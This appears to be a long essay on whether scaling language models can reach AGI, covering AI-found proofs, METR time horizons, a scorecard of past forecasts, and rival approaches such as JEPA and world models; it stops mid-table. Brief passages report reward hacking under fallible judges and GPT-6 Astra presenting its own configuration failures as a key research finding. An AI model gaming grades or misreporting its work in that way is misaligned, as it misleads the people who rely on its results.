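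Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mathematically that scaling one model cannot produce AGI. They imagine a world of separate tasks, each of which varies in only d independent ways, while the data as a whole have D coordinates. With N training examples, a single learner's error falls roughly as N^(−1/D), while the error of a team of specialists with perfect task assignment falls as N^(−1/d). With a trillion examples, a D of 100 and a d of 10, the factor is 0.76 for the single learner and 0.06 for the team.

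The result depends on assuming that the single learner has no information about the structure in its data. Neural networks find such structure, and if one network can identify which task it has been given, it can behave like the whole team. Teams of agents also run on LLMs, so even a sound version of the argument would support using scaled models differently more than it would support switching to another technology.

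### New ideas

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs a neurosymbolic company, compares an LLM to "a very, very dense net". In his view, more data and parameters make the mesh finer but always leave holes. He told the publication Transformer that a trained model, with its fixed design and weights, can recombine what it has stored but cannot form truly new concepts.

In 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to a century of continuous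 work by one agent.

Credit for the idea is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people may have suggested the method the agents used to prove the theorem.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is better evidence of originality. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI released a computer-checked refutation, and Anthropic posted another, which gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude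 model found the core algorithm with no human input. Computer scientists had based many results on the assumption that no such method exists, so the published literature suggested the opposite answer.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. To compute the permanent of a square table of numbers, one multiplies together one entry from each row and column, then adds up the products for every possible selection. The determinant is the same sum with some of the signs reversed, which allows a shortcut that computes it in a modest number of steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The question had been open since the late 1970s, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the proof the year's most important result in the field so far.

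In mathematics, the claim that LLMs cannot produce new ideas has turned out to be false. Even if these proofs recombine known techniques, so do most proofs by people, including leading mathematicians, so this is no reason to expect a limit on AI alone.

Marcus and other neurosymbolic researchers could reply that the proof checker is itself a symbolic program, so the successes support combining neural networks with symbolic methods. This is a fair point about the whole system, but it gives less support to the claim that scaling neural networks is a mistake, because the networks supplied the ideas that the checker confirmed.

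### Fields where answers are hard to check

Mathematics suits AI because a computer can verify a finished proof. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and that 10,000 agents try independently. About ten will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. A proof checker can then identify the correct proofs.

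Suppose a model writes about 10,000 business plans, of which ten are good, and a reviewer accepts every good plan but also 5% of the bad ones. The reviewer will accept the ten good plans and about 500 bad ones, so an accepted plan has only a 2% chance of being good. Using more compute to generate more plans increases both numbers but doesn't change that chance.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. If the grade comes from a proof checker or a program's tests, higher scores usually mean better work. If it comes from a fallible judge, the model also learns to do things that raise its grade without improving its work. In many situations, it is unclear which action deserves the reward. A model can therefore become superhuman at proving theorems without improving as much at deciding which questions are worth asking. Progress is uneven even among fields where work can be checked. Lee found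 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in programming.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, most of which is of the kind that is harder to check. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

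Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the November round used newer models, but again none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, against 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's general index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious obstacle to using models as the judges that open-ended fields lack.

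The result "none on any task" understates what the models can do. A model that meets 82% of the criteria still fails, although its draft may save someone hours. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and the staff now partly automate that work. If a test drops the tasks that models have mastered, it will keep recording failures even as models master more tasks. The tasks also come from one small research organisation.

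The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Progress in work that only people can judge is therefore fast, but it started from a very low level, and in July the best system still failed on about five projects in six.

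## How the forecasts have fared

Sceptics and enthusiasts have both made public predictions about AI, and some are now old enough to check. A prediction can be checked only if it makes an exact claim that some result could show to be wrong. By that standard, sceptics who expected progress to slow soon were mostly mistaken, and so were enthusiasts who expected AI to overtake people by 2025. Neither side's view of AGI has been decisively tested yet.

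### The wall of 2022

Gary Marcus made the best-known sceptical prediction in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", and pointed to studies of models larger than GPT-3 in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

Marcus's claim implied that the next, larger model would reason little better than GPT-3. GPT-4 came out a year after he made the claim, with about 70 times GPT-3's training compute. METR later measured time horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3 and about five minutes for GPT-4. This result contradicts the claim, and the test is fairly clean because most of both models' ability came from pretraining.

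One of Marcus's examples shows how quickly such evidence can become outdated. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. That was good evidence about GPT-3, but larger models soon stopped making mistakes of this kind. Marcus's forecast about truthfulness was more accurate, since some of the best models still guess when they lack the facts.

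He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling "wouldn't get us to AGI". The text supports that reading too, because he argued in it that predicting words better is different from understanding them. So the essay made a near-term claim that failed and a long-term one that is still unresolved.

### Disappointment in 2024 and 2025

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more careful about timing. In June 2024 they argued in *AI hype*, a series of essays in their newsletter, that scaling would eventually run out. They thought developers might have a couple of powers of ten of scaling left, or might already be done. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

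Narayanan and Kapoor raised the possibility that developers had already finished scaling, which turned out to be wrong. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 25 times the training compute of GPT-4. But their full claim allowed for a couple of powers of ten more compute, so it would fail only if models kept improving well beyond 100 times GPT-4's compute. They also observed that LLMs did poorly on tests of unfamiliar tasks, which was true at the time but is much less true since GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Their safest prediction was that researchers would remain bad at judging how far the current approach could go.

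Doubts about scaling spread through the industry in autumn 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported in quick succession that new pretraining runs had brought smaller gains than developers had hoped. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote that December that, until the month before, most of the industry had expected model scaling to continue for the foreseeable future. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", as Marcus reported in *Fortune*.

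The news reports would have been wrong if pretraining alone had produced a much better model. OpenAI's next attempt, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was very large and expensive but trailed smaller reasoning models in mathematics and programming, so the reports were right about pretraining. Andreessen's broader claim about abilities was proved wrong within weeks, when o3 scored far higher than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024.

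GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and its time horizon, as measured by METR, was almost exactly on the long-run trend. This does not support the conclusion of many users, who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and took the smaller improvement as a sign that scaling was over. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, lists METR's time horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, which had come out 113 days earlier. The increase is 0.57 of a doubling, and the long-run trend of one doubling every 196 days (METR, 2026) implies 0.58.

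In a February 2025 *Fortune* article, Marcus wrote that AGI was increasingly unlikely in the near term, and no developer has reached it by his standards. He also expected extra inference compute to help with mathematics and programming, where developers can produce plenty of verified training data, but not to work well in the open-ended real world. He was right about where progress would be fastest. But he said the gains would probably fail to "rescue" the industry, and they went on to include proofs of famous open problems.

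He also told readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon", which sets no deadline, so no result could refute it. In November 2026, 21 months later, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's recent blockbuster stock market listing.

### Forecasts that came too early

Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. One ordinary mental task that people still did better by then would be enough to refute this, and there were many. The best models at that point failed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours, and nearly half of ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles.

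Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training new ones. Gary Marcus replied in 2022 that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hospitals still needed radiologists, so Hinton's advice was wrong. Marcus's point is weaker evidence against the prediction itself, because a program can read scans better than a radiologist without being able to do the rest of the job. Like Hinton's, forecasts about AI often go from predicting test results to predicting economic change, which usually takes longer.

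### What METR measured in November 2026

Time horizons offer the most widely used check on such forecasts. To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its results on tasks of different lengths:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and σ is again an S-shaped function.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Forecasts of a slowdown over those 20 months were wrong by a wide margin.

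The doubling time of METR's horizons is more certain than the horizons are. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that, of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, it had timed people on only five and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long people take through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be between 12 and 62 hours. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so an error of that size hardly affects the argument over whether progress has stalled.

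Another problem is that METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in task length as equally hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through the easier range in 2024 and 2025, so part of the speed-up measured in that period may be an artefact of the formula. The later doublings, from five hours upwards, are in the range where difficulty rises more steadily.

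Scores on hard exams also rose steeply. The best result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, the best score was 8% in early 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, although that model could use tools.

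All of these tests have checkable answers. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where RL works best. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

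In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data implied about 12 minutes.

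That gap is evidence that benchmark tasks are tidier than office work, but its size is misleading. Naam's 26.7 hours is a reconstructed horizon for 80% success, yet it is as long as the horizon METR measured for 50% success, so the extrapolation overshoots METR's data. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the jobs staff give a model are impossible or too vague to complete, its success rate cannot exceed 80% even on short jobs, and its 80% horizon will be close to zero however capable it is.

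### Forecasters who gave numbers

Forecasts that state a number and a date are much easier to judge. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, published one for AI time horizons at the end of the year. Within two months, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate prompted Cotra to withdraw the forecast and raise it more than fourfold in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

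*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* checks a forecast of how well models perform when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament of "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting events.

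| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI achieved it in July 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 1 hour in February 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on the coding test SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month |
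| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Forecast for models without written reasoning, 2026 | More than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026 |

Some forecasts were too high and others too low. Cotra's first forecast was close, and the corrected one was less accurate, though METR has since changed its tasks and Cotra had warned that horizons this long might be impossible to measure. One miss by the superforecasters proves little, because an event with a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times, but it does show that well-calibrated generalists did not expect the progress of 2025.

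*AI 2027* was too fast on both measures in 2025 but may have been too slow on another. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It also judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the scenario. Anthropic had METR redact the strongest evidence from the report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

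### What experts believe

Nobody can yet check survey opinions against outcomes. In the AAAI survey, 76% of researchers doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would lead to AGI, but the question included no date and didn't specify whether "current approaches" covered RL and long reasoning, which were only months old in commercial models.

More recently, in November 2026, an expert panel convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) concluded that scaling was reaching limits and that the future pace of AI was impossible to predict. Both can be true, because progress may also come from other sources, but together they make a weak forecast, since either a slowdown or an acceleration would be consistent with them.

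### Wrong about next year, unrefuted about AGI

A sceptic who wrongly predicted that progress would soon stall can still be right that scaling alone will never produce AGI. Only reaching AGI through scaling alone would disprove the second claim, and any improvement short of that is compatible with it.

Near-term results can still make the long-term claim less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives a 50% chance to the theory that LLMs cannot reach AGI because they only recombine what they have read. Suppose also that the chance of LLMs solving at least one famous open problem by the end of 2026 is 20% if the theory is true and 70% if it is false. If LLMs do solve one by then, that person's belief in the theory should fall from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 22%.

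A defender could reply that the theory never implied anything about open problems. Belief in it would then stay at 50%, but the defender could no longer count models' failures as evidence for it. Marcus can't consistently give this reply, because his *Fortune* article used the mistakes of xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with 15 times the compute of Grok 2, as evidence that scaling had failed.

Changing definitions can also make a claim untestable. Frontier developers no longer rely on pretraining alone, so nobody is running the experiment that would refute "pure scaling will not reach AGI". If a reasoning model trained with RL reached AGI next year, a sceptic could say that it wasn't pure scaling. Enthusiasts can avoid refutation in the same way. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared in 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that what remained was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient.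 If every better method counts as efficiency, no new idea could show that scaling was insufficient.

A claim about the pace of AI progress needs a scale as well as a date. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Without such units, the same models can show "exponential progress" on one graph and "hitting a wall" on another. People could therefore check only the forecasts that named a particular test, a score and a date.

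Williams, a philosopher sympathetic to scepticism, proposes a version of it that avoids the mistakes of 2022. His "responsible sceptics" accept that AI's abilities are rising fast, and they neither predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall nor assume that human intelligence depends on something machines could never copy. They doubt three forecasts about speed and scale: that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world within years. Williams considers none of the reasons for doubt decisive, and thinks the strongest of them give no grounds for disputing the direction in which AI is heading.

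This kind of scepticism is more informative because it can be proved wrong. If AI research speeds itself up only weakly, METR's doubling time of 3.6 months should stop shrinking and begin to lengthen as developers run short of cheap ways to add compute. If the doubling time keeps shrinking through 2027, including on tasks that need judgement, responsible sceptics will have been wrong about speed as well.

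## The other approaches and what they have shown

The case for spreading investment depends partly on how good the alternatives to LLMs are. By December 2026, no alternative had matched LLMs at programming, mathematics or general office work. World models had achieved the most, mainly on short physical tasks, and their builders want more data and compute. Reinforcement learning without human data has produced superhuman board game players but has achieved little on problems that researchers can't turn into games. Most other alternatives work best alongside an LLM.

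### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

Yann LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including details nobody could foresee, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA model predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can leave those details out. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

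Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for video that they built at Meta with LeCun. Its training has four steps:

1. The system cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns each visible patch into a list of numbers, which serves as its description.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes those descriptions and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the hidden patches' descriptions.
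4. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the correct descriptions. Training then reduces the difference between the two.

In symbols, training minimises

|P(E(x), m) − E′(y)|

Here x is the clip with patches hidden, y is the full clip, m marks the hidden positions, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the copy. If the encoder gave every patch the same description, the predictor would always be right and the system would learn nothing. To prevent this, the copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's past weights, and training never adjusts them directly.

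Both networks are transformers, so JEPA changes what the network predicts more than its architecture. It also benefits from scale. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point. Growing the encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5 points, and longer training added 0.8. Together with longer, higher-resolution clips, these changes raised accuracy from 84.2% to 88.2%.

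The team also connected the encoder to an LLM, so that JEPA supplemented the LLM rather than replacing it. The combination set records for its size on several tests of answering questions about videos.

### A robot arm that plans

Predicting hidden patches does not teach a model what its actions would cause, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor uses the current scene and a movement of the arm to predict the encoder's description of the next frame.

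To plan, the system starts from a photograph of the goal. It tries 800 possible movements in the predictor, keeps those whose predicted results come closest to the description of the goal, and samples new movements near them. After ten rounds, it makes the best movement, looks at the scene again and repeats the process.

The team tested this in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model they had trained to imitate human operators.

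| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the large gaps mean more than the small ones.

A comparison with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, tests LeCun's main claim more directly. On the same chip, planning one movement took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2. Picking up and placing an object requires up to 18 movements, so one attempt can take over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never succeeded at this task. This is good evidence that predicting descriptions makes planning faster, although V-JEPA 2's developers ran both systems and knew of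 no earlier use of Cosmos to control a robot.

The system had serious limits. The researchers had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked. They also had to supply two intermediate photographs for each pick-and-place task, because the system could not plan that far ahead. With each step, prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans multiplies. With only ten options per movement, there are 10¹⁸ possible plans for a sequence of 18 movements.

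LeCun has since founded AMI Labs in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos' investment office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In a statement reported by the Singapore Economic Development Board, the company said its systems would predict "how actions lead to consequences" and plan with those predictions. Transformer reports that advocates hope such models will eventually plan abstract work too, such as launching a product in a new market. The robot results are little evidence for that, because the planner was given its goal as a photograph, and a goal like a successful product launch can't be specified that way.

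### Worlds generated frame by frame

Other developers build world models that do generate images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turned a written description into a scene that a user could explore. It produced 24 frames a second, each based on the description, the earlier frames and the user's actions. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) explain that generating a scene this way is harder than generating a whole video at once, because errors accumulate. If, for illustration, each frame had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting error, the chance of at least one in a minute (1,440 frames) would be 1 − 0.999^1440, or about 76%.

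Genie 3 kept its scenes largely consistent for a few minutes. The range of actions was narrow, and the model struggled to simulate interactions between several characters. It could not reproduce real places exactly, and text in its scenes was often illegible unless the user had supplied the wording.

Its successor, Genie 4, reached subscribers in November 2026, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*. It adds sound and is more realistic, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists most of the same limits and a session length of about a minute. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* that viewers of the demonstrations noticed a castle tower changing from square to round, and that Google's examples include no reproducible test of physics.

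Genie 4 relies on Google's Gemini models. One processes the frames, plans what should happen next and checks that it happened. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and Genie simulates the robot carrying it out. Google also hopes to train AI agents inside the generated worlds, which would ease the shortage of practice environments for RL.

World Labs, co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has criticised such generators, including one of its own, for showing "what a viewer would see, not what is". Its newer model, Atlas, assigns each image a position in three-dimensional space and can usually reconstruct a real scene from two or three photographs, according to *Atlas* (2026). Atlas is a transformer. The company reports that it improves with more training compute and expects this to continue.

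Odyssey, another startup, has the clearest physics result. *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026) reports that Odyssey-3 Pro scored a record 66.1 on a test in which a model continues videos of real experiments with fluids, light, magnets, heat and solid objects. The test compares the model's prediction with what actually happened, which is stricter than judging whether a video looks plausible. The same base model can also control robots, cars and drones, according to *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base* (Popa, 2026). Demonstrations on several machines show that the model can be adapted widely, but they don't show how often it fails.

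Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as LLMs did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks. Some startups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

World models may avoid the shortage of text, but they still need scaling, and recording the data could be expensive. At an assumed $20 an hour, recording a million hours, about the amount V-JEPA 2 trained on, would cost roughly $20 million. A hundred times as much would cost $2 billion, more than any of these startups raised in its latest round.

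### Learning without human data

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the best example of a system that learned without human examples. It started with only the rules of chess, Go or shogi and played against itself. For each position, its network produced a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then looked several moves ahead and produced better move probabilities, π. Once the game ended with result z, training reduced

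(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

One term in AlphaZero's training objective made its network's forecasts of the game's result more accurate, and another trained the network to choose the moves that its search ranked highest. A better network made the next search stronger, so the program kept improving. In 1,000 games against the leading chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's games. Besides compute, the method depends on features of board games that most work lacks. The program can simulate every move exactly, and every game has a clear result. Two players moving at random sometimes reach checkmate, so the program can learn even from its first games.

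Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and only one of ten options is correct at each step. An agent acting at random would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Pretraining gives LLMs enough early successes to learn from, but a system without human data needs another way to get them, such as a long series of easier tasks.

DeepMind has applied the method beyond board games. In 2022 its AlphaTensor system found faster ways to multiply certain small matrices by treating the search for an algorithm as a single-player game. Researchers still had to define the moves and the score, which is much harder to do for tasks such as running a business or designing a biology experiment.

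David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, wants to remove that limitation. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, through its own experience. Huang and Lin, writing for one of its lead investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say it will use no pretraining. The company raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest seed round, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it has since hired several Google DeepMind veterans, but it has no product.

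Ineffable Intelligence is making the most direct attempt to replace LLMs, and it will need a great deal of compute. It has chosen Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Richard Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, has the related aim of building agents that keep learning for as long as people use them, as Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital.

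### Joining networks to explicit rules

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is a neurosymbolic system for solving geometry problems. A symbolic engine derives every fact it can from the problem. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds an extra point or line, and the engine runs again. For example, when the problem is to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the language model can add the midpoint of the third side. The line from that point to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two identical halves, and the engine can then finish the proof.

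AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which general LLMs could not do at the time. In July 2025, general-purpose reasoning models reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a geometry engine. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine gave it an early lead in one subject, but larger models trained with RL then caught up.

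Rule-based systems can still save a lot of money. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, which has no neural network. It solves ARC-AGI puzzles by searching for a short program that reproduces the examples, such as "reflect the grid" instead of a list of every coloured square. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, or less than half a cent for all 120.

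That is low compared with the 54% that a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had reached by the end of 2025. Combining AlexNot with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest with about 24% gave a more useful result. Together they scored 31.53%, so the symbolic program must have solved puzzles that the network missed. Case and Danger do not want the field to abandon neural networks either, and they suggest ways LLMs could turn themselves into hybrids.

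Commercial evidence is weaker. Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, sells a neurosymbolic system for generating scientific hypotheses. In an early trial, an engineer asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, and the company reports that its system proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's journalists gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced a similar design. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so the trial doesn't show that the system can invent something an LLM cannot.

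### Networks that fire like neurons

Spiking neural networks imitate the brain's signals more closely. An ordinary artificial neuron passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron accumulates its input over time and sends a pulse only when the total reaches a threshold. A common version follows the rule

V(t + 1) = λV(t) + I(t)

V is the neuron's charge, I is its input and λ is the share of charge it keeps at each step. Suppose λ is 0.9, the threshold is 1 and each input is 0.3. The charge rises from 0.3 to 0.57, 0.81 and then 1.03, so the neuron fires on the fourth input and resets. With inputs of 0.05, the charge never exceeds 0.5, so the neuron never fires.

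Spiking neural networks can use less energy, because a chip designed for spikes does no work for neurons that aren't firing. Intel's Hala Point computer (2024) can simulate 1.15 billion spiking neurons on at most 2,600 watts, roughly the power of an electric kettle. But these networks are harder to train. Developers normally improve a network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect its output, and in a spiking network a small change usually makes no difference to whether a neuron fires. Researchers get around this by treating the firing threshold as a smooth slope during training.

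The largest tests have built on existing LLMs. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built SpikingBrain, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, by training an existing LLM on about 150 billion more tokens, a small fraction of what an LLM normally needs. They reported results close to those of comparable open models, with about 69% of the spiking signals inactive. So far, this is a way to reduce the cost of running language models, and the full energy saving requires special chips. It does not show that spikes provide any of the abilities sceptics say LLMs lack.

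### Small specialist models

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one giant model with many small ones, each expert in a single field. For example, a general model would split up a question about a new drug and send the parts to a biochemistry model and a legal model. Each specialist might have 3 to 32 billion parameters, and some could run on a phone.

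To train a specialist model, developers would build a knowledge graph, a network of checked facts and the relations between them. A program can then follow chains of these relations to generate practice questions. If the graph records that a drug blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down a second drug, the program can generate a question about what happens when a patient takes both. Because the answers come from the graph rather than another model, this should avoid model collapse.

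Lower running costs are the strongest argument for the plan. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, so a specialist model with 8 billion parameters needs a fiftieth of the computation of a general model with 400 billion. The saving is smaller compared with mixture-of-experts models, which already use only part of their network for each token.

Coordination is a weakness, because if an answer depends on five specialists that are each right 95% of the time, all five will be right only 77% of the time. People must also build and maintain the graphs, which brings back the hand-made knowledge that Sutton warned against in *The Bitter Lesson*. Belova and colleagues argue that LLMs reason deeply only where rigorous abstractions already exist, as in mathematics and programming. But those are also the fields where a computer can check answers, and their plan would not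 by itself make business strategy or historical judgement easier to check.

Many small models depend on large ones because developers make them by distillation. Specialist models can take over routine work from frontier LLMs, but their results have not shown that developers can do without frontier LLMs.

### Where the money goes

The table compares the 2025 capital spending of four of the largest AI companies, taken from their financial results, with the latest funding rounds of five startups. The figures for World Labs and Unreasonable Labs come from Transformer, and Odyssey's comes from Dotson (2026), *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*.

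| Company | Approach | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mainly scaling | $131 billion in 2025 |
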